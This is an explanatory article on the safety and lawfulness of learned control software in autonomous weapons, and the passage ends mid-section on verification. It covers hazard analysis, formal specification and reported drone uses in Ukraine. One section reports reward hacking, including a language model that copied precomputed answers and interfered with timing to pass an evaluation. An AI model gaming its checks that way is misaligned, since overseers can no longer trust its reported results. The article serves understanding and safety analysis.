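# Safety and Lawfulness of Learned Control Software in Autonomous Weapons

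## Autonomous weapons and learned controllers

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Such weapons predate the current wave of artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, could find and attack enemy radar transmitters without an operator choosing the transmitter. Engineers used to write out the rules a weapon followed, but they can now train parts of its software on examples or in simulation. Training produces a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with thousands or millions of coefficients that nobody can read as a list of rules.

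The controller is the software that turns sensor readings into commands for steering, speed and other actions. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training. Someone has to judge whether a weapon with a learned controller may go into service, but no current method fully guarantees how such software will behave against an enemy trying to defeat it.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomous weapons are defined by what they do, whatever their shape or the sophistication of their computers. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that needs no further input to attack is therefore autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) proposes nearly the same wording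 but adds "machine-based", to exclude combat dogs and human soldiers, and "if properly functioning", so that a weapon with a temporary fault remains subject to the rules that govern it. States meeting in Geneva agreed on a similar characterisation in 2026.

A person actively controls a remotely operated weapon from another location, and may make every decision about targets and force. A semi-autonomous weapon falls between remotely operated and autonomous weapons. It engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may track them, time the shot and home in without help. The word "group" is the hard part of this definition. The Department of Defense counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific group, but considers a model of tank a general class, which does not qualify. A United Nations transcript of the Geneva expert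 group records the same understanding, that a system still counts as autonomous if people name only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack.

Even so, the distinction can be unclear in use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that a human selected those targets in any useful sense.

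Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what its operators allow it to do as well as what it can do. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target. Just Security classifies the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users operate as a semi-autonomous one. A change of procedure could make its use autonomous without any visible change to the aircraft.

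None of these definitions mentions learning. Lundgren and Wood point out that a purely mechanical device can meet the standard definition, and that even landmines do. They also object to definitions that require a weapon to keep learning in the field, because a weapon that changed its own program in use almost certainly could not pass the testing that states must do before fielding it. Unless stated otherwise, the learned controllers discussed here finish training before the weapon enters service, and their coefficients then stay fixed.

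### The control loop of a port interceptor

In an invented example, a small interceptor drone hovers over a port to guard it against attack drones. A corridor for civil helicopters runs beside the port. The interceptor can fly at up to 40 m/s and brake at up to 10 m/s². A learned controller steers it, and separate software, called a classifier, labels each radar track (a series of radar echoes joined into the path of one object). Once an operator has activated the system, it selects and engages attack drones with no further input, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

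The interceptor works by repeating a loop many times a second.

1. Sensing comes first. Radar and onboard instruments measure where things are and how fast they move, including the interceptor itself. Engineers mostly write this part by hand, using established signal processing and statistics, although they can train parts of it.
2. The classifier then labels each track as an attack drone, a helicopter, a bird or something else, usually with a score for confidence. Of the five steps this is the likeliest to involve learning, since nobody has managed to write down good rules for what a truck or a drone looks like from every angle.
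3. Next comes the choice of a target. A typical hand-written rule might require the label "attack drone", a confidence score above some threshold and a position inside the defended area, and then rank the candidates by how soon they could reach the port. A developer could train this step too.
4. The controller issues commands for steering and speed. In many machines this is hand-written, often with a planning program on top and simple feedback rules beneath it. In the port interceptor it is learned.
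5. Last is the use of force. Conditions for arming and for breaking off an attack lend themselves to hand-written rules. The Department of Defense, for example, requires a weapon to end an engagement or obtain operator input if it cannot finish within the time and area that its commander intended, and a programmer can write such limits as plain comparisons of numbers.

Developers don't have to divide the software this way. A single network could turn raw sensor data into steering commands, which would merge several steps and leave an examiner fewer places to look. A hand-written step can also produce the wrong result if its input is wrong. If the classifier labels a helicopter as an attack drone, the target rule in step 3 can work perfectly and still select the helicopter.

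Steering is also more complicated than labelling a single photograph because each command changes where the interceptor is, and so changes the readings for the next pass through the loop. A small error can therefore carry the interceptor into a situation slightly outside its training, where the next error may be larger.

### Classical control and reinforcement learning

Classical control begins with a model of how the machine moves. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write it as

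$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ (for the interceptor, its position and velocity), $u_k$ is the command and $w_k$ is disturbance such as a gust. The function $f_k$ gives the next state. With the model in hand, an engineer chooses a rule for $u_k$ and tries to prove something about every path the machine could take under it.

El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, shows how this goes with an oven. An oven's temperature $T$ drifts towards a resting level, at a speed proportional to the gap, with a constant $k > 0$ (here a cooling rate and no longer a step number). The resting level is $T_{\text{off}}$ with the heater off and $T_{\text{on}}$ with the heater at full power, and a heater setting $u$ between 0 and 1 places it proportionally between the two. The controller uses the setting

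$$u = \frac{T_{\text{desired}} - T_{\text{off}}}{T_{\text{on}} - T_{\text{off}}}$$

which puts the resting level exactly at the desired temperature. The gap to the desired temperature then shrinks as $e^{-kt}$, whatever the starting temperature.

The usual tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function, a quantity $V$ that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and never increases while the system runs. For the oven, $V = |T - T_{\text{desired}}|$ works. Over any interval $\Delta t$, it is multiplied by $e^{-k\Delta t}$, which is less than 1, so the oven is stable. This proof covers infinitely many starting temperatures and requires no experiments.

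The proof depends on assumptions about the oven. Suppose the oven settles at 70°F with the heater off and 470°F at full power, and the goal is 200°F, so that $u = 0.325$. If the heater has aged and full power now reaches only 370°F, the oven settles at 167.5°F with the same setting. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about the heater no longer holds. A controller that adjusted the heater in response to the thermometer would do better. With robust control, engineers go further and prove stability for a whole range of disturbances, though they must state that range in advance.

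A port interceptor is a good deal harder to model than an oven. Its target may dodge, and the equations for fast flight in gusty air may be uncertain or too slow to compute. That is the attraction of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Here the controller goes by the name of a policy, written $\pi$, and training looks for the policy with the highest value of

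$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

In this formula, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the policy takes, and $r$ is the reward for that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ denotes an average over all flights that could occur under the policy, with their different starting points, winds and opponents. For the interceptor, designers might award points for stopping an attack drone and deduct points for entering the helicopter corridor.

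Because $J$ depends only on that average, a high score puts no useful limit on the worst case. Suppose policy A scores 95 on every flight and never enters the corridor. Policy B scores 100 on 999 flights in 1,000, but on the remaining flight it crosses the corridor and scores −1,000. B averages 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 98.9, so the formula ranks B above A.

The obvious remedy is a bigger penalty. At −10,000 the average for B falls to 89.9 and A wins. But a policy that crossed the corridor once in 10,000 flights would average about 99 with that same penalty, and would win again. In general, if a crossing scores $-C$ and happens on a fraction $p$ of flights, the formula favours crossing whenever

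$$p < \frac{5}{100 + C}$$

so any finite penalty leaves some rate of crossings that training will tolerate in exchange for five more points elsewhere.

If the score has a ceiling, the average does limit how often disasters happen. With a ceiling of 100 and a true mean of 98.9, at most one flight in 1,000 can score −1,000 or worse. This bound is useful, but it limits only frequency, and only among flights like those in training. In practice, designers have to estimate the true mean from a finite number of simulated flights, and an event with a probability of one in a million has about a 90 per cent chance of never occurring in 100,000 independent flights. Discounting can also hide later penalties. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 300 steps ahead counts for about 5 per cent of its full value.

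Developers can write safety into the training problem as constraints separate from the reward. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that must hold at every step, constraints that must hold with a stated probability, and constraints on an expected total. The third kind, like the expected reward, is an average, so a controller can satisfy it even if its worst flight is far less safe than its mean.

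Formal proof is possible for both classical and learned controllers, but it has limits. Once training has ended, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so one can try to prove things about it, and a proof about a classical controller no longer applies if the model it relies on is wrong. The two approaches differ mainly in their starting points. Brunke and colleagues describe the control tradition as obtaining guarantees for known operating conditions, and reinforcement learning as traditionally giving up formal guarantees to gain adaptability. El Mabsout notes that controllers trained on the same reward can behave very differently, and that changing the simulation's random seed can be enough to cause this. Test results for one trained network are therefore weak evidence about its retrained successor.

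### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it operates in. Developers commonly train controllers in simulation because trial and error with a real aircraft is slow and dangerous. The first shift then occurs when the software moves from the simulator to a real aircraft, and engineers call this the sim-to-real gap. Real motors respond late, and real air does not follow the simulator's equations, so a controller that flew well in the simulator may fail outside it.

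Conditions can also change after the interceptor enters service. For example, the port may put up new cranes that reflect radar, or a helicopter operator may buy a quieter model. The interceptor and its software are unchanged since testing, but the surroundings now differ somewhat from the test conditions. For this reason, before senior officials approve certain autonomous weapons for fielding, the Department of Defense requires a monitoring regime that can detect changes in the system's environment, data inputs and use.

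In war, the enemy will also cause distribution shift on purpose, by looking for conditions the designers did not think of and creating them. Good average performance across simulated or test flights gives little protection against an enemy who can choose the conditions of the next flight. This is the central concern about learned controllers in weapons, more than the chance that a network will fail under ordinary conditions.

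### Working, safe and lawful

Three questions about the port interceptor are easy to confuse: whether it stops attack drones often enough to be worth having, whether it is safe, and whether its use is lawful.

Safety here mostly means avoiding unintended engagements, in which force is used against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack, and accidents such as a collision in the helicopter corridor. An interceptor that never left its hovering point would be very safe in this sense but useless. For the Department of Defense, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and does not mean never engaging. An interceptor could equally be effective but unsafe, for example if it stopped every attack drone in its trials but flew through the helicopter corridor to do so.

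Lawfulness depends on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most for these weapons:

- Distinction: the parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and must spare civilians and civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
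- Precautions: they must take all feasible steps to verify their targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

A weapon can satisfy the first two questions and still raise problems with the third. If the interceptor meets an attack drone directly above a crowded ferry, it may hit the drone exactly as its operator intended, and the falling wreckage may still cause civilian harm out of proportion to the gain. Whether the attack is lawful depends on what the people who activated the weapon expected and what precautions they took, so measuring steering accuracy cannot settle the question.

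### What is in service or on trial

Since the 1970s, ships have defended against incoming missiles with radar-guided guns that pick their own targets, because a human could not respond fast enough. Newer claims concern weapons that use trained software to search for targets on land, and most of these claims come from the war in Ukraine.

One case is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target). Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. A second case is a drone strike that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and investigators who examined the wreckage concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, according to International Business Times'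 *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. They said people sent the drone towards the area and its software then picked the exact target, most likely some propane tanks. Such software typically learns from thousands of images to recognise broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". The drone's onboard computer was a small commercial Nvidia module. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the module is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

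The physical evidence for autonomy was the onboard computer and the lack of communication antennas. This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio at the end, but weaker evidence about who chose the target. A drone without a radio link could also be semi-autonomous, homing on a target an operator had picked before launch. The investigators may have had more evidence, such as the software itself, but outsiders cannot check it, and the investigators belong to one side in the war.

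Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* relays an interview in which Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the drone maker Aero Center, described a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about 2024. Ten quadcopters flew to a set area and attacked whatever their software found there, with no link back to a human. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found, in his words, a couple of soldiers and one truck. Nobody has published footage, and a count of two bodies and a truck does not give an error rate, because the inspection could not show what the other drones attacked or missed. The test was not repeated, reportedly because Ukrainian rules effectively reserve the final decision to strike for a human. Kokhanovskyi now works on automatic interception of Russian Shahed attack drones, a real counterpart to the port interceptor, which also requires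 a person to confirm the attack.

Disputes over whether a weapon acted autonomously can remain unresolved for years. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the targets on their screens, but according to Just Security, each drone could adjust its path after losing the radio signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. The drones were probably semi-autonomous weapons, despite their extensive use of AI.

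Just Security found no reports that the United States has fielded fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also no official statement that it has not. Pentagon policy requires an approval process for such weapons rather than banning them, so the lack of reports does little to show whether any have been fielded. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that automatically identify targets. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although monitoring is how a military would notice distribution shift. The ten projects include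 decision aids as well as weapons, and some are at an early stage, so these figures cannot be generalized to autonomous weapons.

Public information does not always establish how far humans took part in a given attack, as the Turkish broadcaster A News observes in its account of the Geneva talks. Even less is public about how much of a weapon's software is learned. The accounts from Ukraine mostly concern recognition, which is step 2 of the loop, and to some extent navigation. The V2U, for example, reportedly finds its way by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. The accounts give little indication of whether the steering itself is learned or whether a classical controller follows whatever the recognition software has picked out. Learned controllers have flown fighter aircraft in trials, under safeguards discussed later. Whether they also fly small armed drones is largely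 unknown, and the lack of published evidence is only weak evidence that they don't, because neither army has a reason to publish.

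## Writing down what safe behaviour means

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Engineers need one before they can prove or test anything, because a proof or test covers only what they have specified. For example, a proof that the port interceptor never enters the helicopter corridor does not cover where the wreckage of its targets falls, or the safety of a helicopter that strays out of the corridor in bad weather.

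Engineers usually write a specification through hazard analysis. They identify what could go wrong, judge how bad and how likely each hazard is, and write requirements to address the ones that matter.

### Hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E

The American military analyses hazards under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The standard defines a mishap as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability.

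The standard can apply to weapons because mishaps are unintentional. Destroying an attack drone is the interceptor's job, so it is not a mishap, but destroying a helicopter is both a mishap and an unintended engagement. The hazard that leads to it might be a classifier that labels some helicopters as attack drones. The list of hazards also has to include cases in which every component works as its designers intended, because the Department of Defense, in its policy on autonomous weapons, counts decoys, jamming, operator mistakes and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure.

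The analyst then assigns each possible mishap to a severity category:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs at least one working day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything less.

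Each category also has a matching level of environmental damage. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. The two judgements together give a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
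| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A collision with a helicopter could kill someone, so it is catastrophic. If the analysts expect it to happen sometime in an interceptor's life ("occasional"), the risk is High. Better design might make it "remote" and lower the risk to Serious. "Remote" means that a collision is unlikely but possible for a single interceptor, and that people can reasonably expect one across a whole fleet. A catastrophic risk never falls to Low. Designers can remove it only by eliminating the hazard, which training and warnings cannot do.

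The top category is coarse for a weapon. One death and fifty deaths are both catastrophic, so the matrix gives the same rating to hitting a two-seat helicopter and a crowded ferry. Programmes may use a tailored matrix only with formal approval.

The Department also ranks the ways of reducing a risk, from most to least effective. The first is to eliminate the hazard, which the port could do for helicopters by basing its interceptors where none fly. Failing that, designers could make the interceptor lighter, so that a collision does less damage, or add a device that interrupts an attack. Warnings come next. Procedures and training come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone against catastrophic or critical mishaps.

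### Extra rigour for software

Software doesn't fit this scheme well, because nobody can estimate its probability of failure in the way they would for a pump or a valve. Past performance of other software is little help, since most software is specific to one application. The Department of Defense therefore has analysts ask how much control the software has over the hazard, and sorts it into five categories:

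1. Autonomous: the software controls the hardware, and nothing else can be relied on to detect a problem and step in safely.
2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safety mechanism has time to step in. (The label is unrelated to the term "semi-autonomous weapon".)
3. Redundant fault tolerant: someone or something else must complete each command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition.
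4. Influential: the software only informs an operator, who doesn't need to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. No safety impact.

The category and the severity together determine how much checking the developers must do. For a catastrophic mishap, categories 1 and 2 both require the maximum, which is analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. So if the port interceptor's developers add a backup monitor that can override the controller, they reduce the risk but must still do all of this work. Moving to category 3 would remove only the code analysis. If that move meant a human completed every command to attack, the interceptor would no longer be an autonomous weapon.

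A programme that skips the work may still continue, but its manager must record a High risk and then decide whether to pay for the missing analysis or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the responsible authority can accept the risk.

The requirement to analyse the code is awkward to apply to a learned controller. The Department's definition of software includes data as well as instructions, so it arguably covers a network's coefficients. But nobody can read the coefficients as rules, so an analyst could complete the code review carefully and learn very little about how the interceptor will fly.

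In *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, a conference talk giving his own views, Christopher Green (2023) pointed out that the military safety standard MIL-STD-882E had no guidance on machine learning. He quoted the cover letter of a January 2021 draft of the next revision, MIL-STD-882F, which called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" and criticised safety analysis for having long assumed deterministic software. The criticism about determinism doesn't quite fit the controllers discussed here, because a network with fixed coefficients normally gives the same output for the same input. The draft's scheme for ranking AI functions was unfinished. Green also described guidelines by Bruce Nagy, a Navy engineer, with fourteen tasks across five stages from requirements to testing.

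The Department updated the 2012 text with Change 1 on 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a commercial catalogue entry, lists Change 1 as active and most current. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force was to publish MIL-STD-882F only if the group recommended a revision and a higher council approved it. There is no public sign that this has happened, so Change 1 is probably still in force, although a commercial catalogue can lag behind the Pentagon's own database. DeLuca and Vega also describe an online course that teaches safety engineers to assess AI using Change 1 together with separate guidance on machine learning.

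Change 1 mostly concerns civilian harm. It added a definition of the term and included measures against such harm among the examples of requirements that a programme must identify and pass on to its suppliers, according to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023). The action plan behind the change called for features such as an abort after launch. Hales lists no changes concerning machine learning.

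### Four requirements for the port interceptor

A hazard analysis of the port might lead to these requirements, among others:

- Corridor: the interceptor stays at least 10 m outside the helicopter corridor throughout its flight.
- Time limit: within 60 seconds of starting a pursuit, it has either finished the engagement or broken off and come to a halt.
- Abort: when it receives an abort command, it breaks off within one second and does not resume.
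- Target: it engages only uncrewed aircraft.

The full specification also needs a minimum for how many attack drones the interceptor stops, or one that never took off would pass.

English sentences like these leave room for argument about what counts as a violation. Temporal logic removes much of that room. It is a notation for statements about what happens over time, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced into the checking of programs in 1977. In a later version for continuous measurements, signal temporal logic, the corridor requirement becomes

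$$\square_{[0,T]}\,\big(d(t) \ge 10\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time since take-off and $T$ is the length of the flight, both in seconds. The function $d(t)$ is the distance in metres from the interceptor to the nearest edge of the corridor, and is negative inside the corridor. The square $\square$ means "always", and its subscript gives the period it covers. The whole line means that the interceptor is at least 10 m outside the corridor at every moment from take-off to landing.

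A computer can check this against a recorded flight, and can also calculate how narrowly the flight passed or failed:

$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T}\,\big(d(t) - 10\big)$$

If the closest approach was 23 m, $\rho$ is 13 and the flight passed. If it was 4 m, $\rho$ is −6 and the flight failed, even though the interceptor never entered the corridor. A recorder that takes ten readings a second records the position of an interceptor moving at 40 m/s only once every 4 m, so between two readings of 10 m the true distance could have dropped to 8 m. The margin has to allow for this as well as for errors in the measured position.

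The time limit also means that a controller flying at full speed must abort by second 56, because braking from 40 m/s at 10 m/s² takes four seconds.

The abort requirement shows how easily a formula can miss its author's meaning. A first attempt might be

$$\square\,\big(\text{abort received} \rightarrow \lozenge_{[0,1]}\,\text{broken off}\big)$$

The arrow means "if … then", and the diamond $\lozenge$ means "at some moment", here within one second. But this formula allows the interceptor to break off for an instant and then resume the attack. Writing $\lozenge_{[0,1]}\,\square\,\text{broken off}$ to the right of the arrow prevents this by requiring the interceptor to break off within one second and stay broken off. An "if … then" statement is also true whenever its first half is false, so if jamming blocks every abort command, the interceptor satisfies either formula whatever it does. The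 designers have to decide separately what it should do when it loses contact.

### Words that sensors cannot measure

The target requirement looks just as easy to write:

$$\square\,\big(\text{engage}(x) \rightarrow \text{uncrewed}(x)\big)$$

The logic is fine, and instruments can measure distance from the corridor. But "uncrewed" means that nobody is on board, and the interceptor has only radar echoes and perhaps camera images to go on. No known formula can calculate from these how many people are inside an aircraft. Size and shape help only up to a point, because Ukraine has converted light aircraft built for a pilot into attack drones, and the two versions can look alike from outside.

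The developers could replace "uncrewed" with "the classifier's score for attack drone is at least 0.99". A computer can check that exactly, but the score doesn't establish that an aircraft is uncrewed, and a crewed helicopter could score 0.995. The developers could also forbid attacks on anything that broadcasts a civil aircraft's identification signal. This is easy to check too, but a helicopter's transmitter can fail, and an enemy can fit a transmitter to an attack drone.

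Weapons used against people raise the same difficulty in a worse form, because the important words in IHL describe status, intention and value. Whether someone is a civilian depends on who they are and what they are doing, and a camera may show only a man carrying a long object. Surrendering means communicating an intention. A programmer could list raised hands and white flags, but the list would miss a wounded soldier who can't lift his arms. For "excessive" harm, one might try

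$$H \le k\,A$$

where $H$ is the expected civilian harm, $A$ is the anticipated military advantage and $k$ is the amount of harm that a unit of advantage can justify. Militaries do estimate part of $H$, using data on weapon effects and on how many people are nearby. Nobody has agreed units for $A$, or a value for $k$. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in 2000 thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh the two sides alike.

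The best-known attempt to formalise these rules is the "ethical governor" that the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues described in 2009. It sat between a robot's decision software and its weapon, and encoded the laws of war and the rules of engagement as logical constraints. The robot could fire only if at least one constraint required it to and none forbade it. Another routine searched for a weapon and firing position that would keep the estimated collateral damage within a limit tied to the target's importance. The team demonstrated the governor in simulation.

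Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, objected that programmers have no definition of a civilian that they could translate into code, since the law defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. This objection seems right about the governor's inputs. The governor's logic can combine the facts "this is a military target" and "this target is important", but something else has to supply them. Arkin answered that the fair comparison is with human soldiers, who also misjudge, and that a machine with no fear for its own life can hold its fire. His answer concerns what future machines might achieve and does not supply the missing definitions.

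In 2013, the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher suggested more modestly that people set a ceiling on collateral damage for each type of target in advance and that the machine stay under it. A ceiling is easy to check, but it can quickly go out of date because a target's military value changes. An enemy radar, for example, may matter much less an hour after an air raid than an hour before it.

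The Pentagon's vocabulary is no more exact. Its definition of an unintended engagement includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", and DeLuca and Vega (2024) note in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that joint military doctrine lacks a clear definition of the "civilian environment". Commanders can work with such phrases by asking what they are for and using their judgement, but a programmer has to replace them with a number or a list.

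Designers could still use a cautious approximation, such as having the weapon treat every person as a civilian. The software would then not have to determine who is legally a civilian, but it would still have to recognise people, and the rule would prevent many lawful attacks.

### When the reward says something else

Developers of a learned controller write down what they want in two places, the specification and the reward. Reward misspecification means that the reward measures the wrong thing, so a controller can earn a high score by doing something its developers never wanted, and raising a penalty does not help.

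Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, documented a simple case in 2016. They used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered the boat in circles to hit them repeatedly. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. The program never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

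The port interceptor could go wrong in a similar way. If the simulator counts an attack drone as stopped whenever its radar track disappears, the controller may learn to chase drones behind the cranes, where the radar loses them. Its score would rise even though the drones were still flying. Green lists training against the wrong cost function (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed) among the causes of hazards in AI systems. A hazard analysis should cover the reward as well as the finished software.

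Making a program more capable does not fix a flawed reward. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt built nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks, and often found that more capable programs scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true goal. In a traffic task that rewarded average speed, a larger network learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that the motorway stayed fast. Behaviour sometimes changed abruptly as the network grew, so good behaviour from a small version was a poor guide to how a larger one would behave.

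Joar Skalse and colleagues proved a related result the same year. Let $J_1$ be the expected score under the reward that developers wrote, and $J_2$ the expected score under the reward they meant. Skalse's team called the pair hackable if some change of policy raises $J_1$ while lowering $J_2$. If the controller can choose among all policies, including random mixtures, every pair is hackable unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not whether training will find it. In 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that language models find such changes. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program faster, and the model took the answer that the scoring software had already computed and interfered with the timing.

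### Narrow and broad specifications

The port's managers ultimately want the interceptor to endanger no helicopter. Nobody can check that requirement, because it depends on recognising every helicopter and on deciding how much danger is too much. Engineers can check the narrower corridor requirement to the metre, but it protects helicopters only if they stay in the corridor and no wreckage falls into it.

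Intermediate versions each have a drawback. "Stay 200 m from anything labelled a helicopter" protects a stray helicopter only if the classifier recognises it. "Stay 200 m from every object except the chosen target" works even if the classifier can't tell a helicopter from a bird, but a flock of gulls could keep the interceptor away from an attack drone.

The choice between a narrow and a broad specification affects how much work falls to verification and how much to validation. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and validation means showing that the specified system does what is needed in its real setting. A narrow specification makes verification feasible, but someone must validate the assumption that helicopters keep to the corridor. A broad one leaves less to validate but provides no exact requirement to verify against. For the port, the narrow requirements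 are the better starting point, provided that whoever writes them lists the assumptions and assigns someone to check them.

Sometimes people can change the setting so that a narrow rule is enough. If the port closes its airspace to crewed aircraft while the interceptor is active, "anything flying inside this boundary" becomes a workable substitute for "uncrewed aircraft", although a lost pilot may occasionally fly in. A port authority may be able to close its airspace, but an army can rarely clear a battlefield of civilians.

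## Proving a controller safe before it is used

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system meets its specification for every input in a stated range, whereas flight tests cover only the flights actually flown. For the port interceptor, developers might be able to prove the corridor, time-limit and abort requirements, but not the target requirement, because sensors cannot measure whether an aircraft is uncrewed.

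### Checking every input at once

The basic problem concerns the network alone. Let $N$ be the network, $X$ a set of inputs and $Y$ a set of permitted outputs. The question is whether

$$N(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

For the interceptor, $X$ might contain every state in which it is within 100 m of the corridor and closing at more than 20 m/s, and $Y$ might contain every braking command. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. If it finds one, the property is false and the developers have a concrete case to study. If it proves none exists, the property holds for all of $X$, which usually contains infinitely many inputs. The verifier may also run out of time before reaching either result.

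Most networks that verifiers handle rely on a simple function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and the output

$$N(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

and suppose the claim to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

Interval arithmetic is the quickest method. It carries a lower and an upper limit through each step of the calculation. Here $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ each lie between 0 and 1, so the method puts their sum between 0 and 2. That upper limit is too high to prove the claim, because the method bounds each term separately, although both could equal 1 only if $x$ were 1 and −1 at once.

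Splitting the range at zero proves the claim. When $x$ is between −1 and 0, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is exactly 0 and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most 1. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is at most 1 and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is exactly 0. The output is therefore at most 1 in both halves.

Another method uses straight lines as limits. Between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the line $(z+1)/2$. Adding the lines for $x$ and $-x$ gives

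$$\frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1$$

which proves the claim without any split, because the two occurrences of $x$ cancel. But the lines are loose in places. At $x = 0$ each line gives ½ where the true value is 0, and in a deep network this slack can build up from layer to layer until the verifier has to split after all.

Splitting into cases makes verification slow. Every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may need two cases, so $n$ of them can produce $2^n$ combinations. With 300 ReLUs that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far too many to check one by one. A cleverer method can skip most of them on many networks, but probably not on all. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it. But a method that quickly settled every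 verification problem would also quickly solve many problems in logic and scheduling that have no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. The Reluplex algorithm extended the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only if repairs don't resolve the violation. In the experiments, it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

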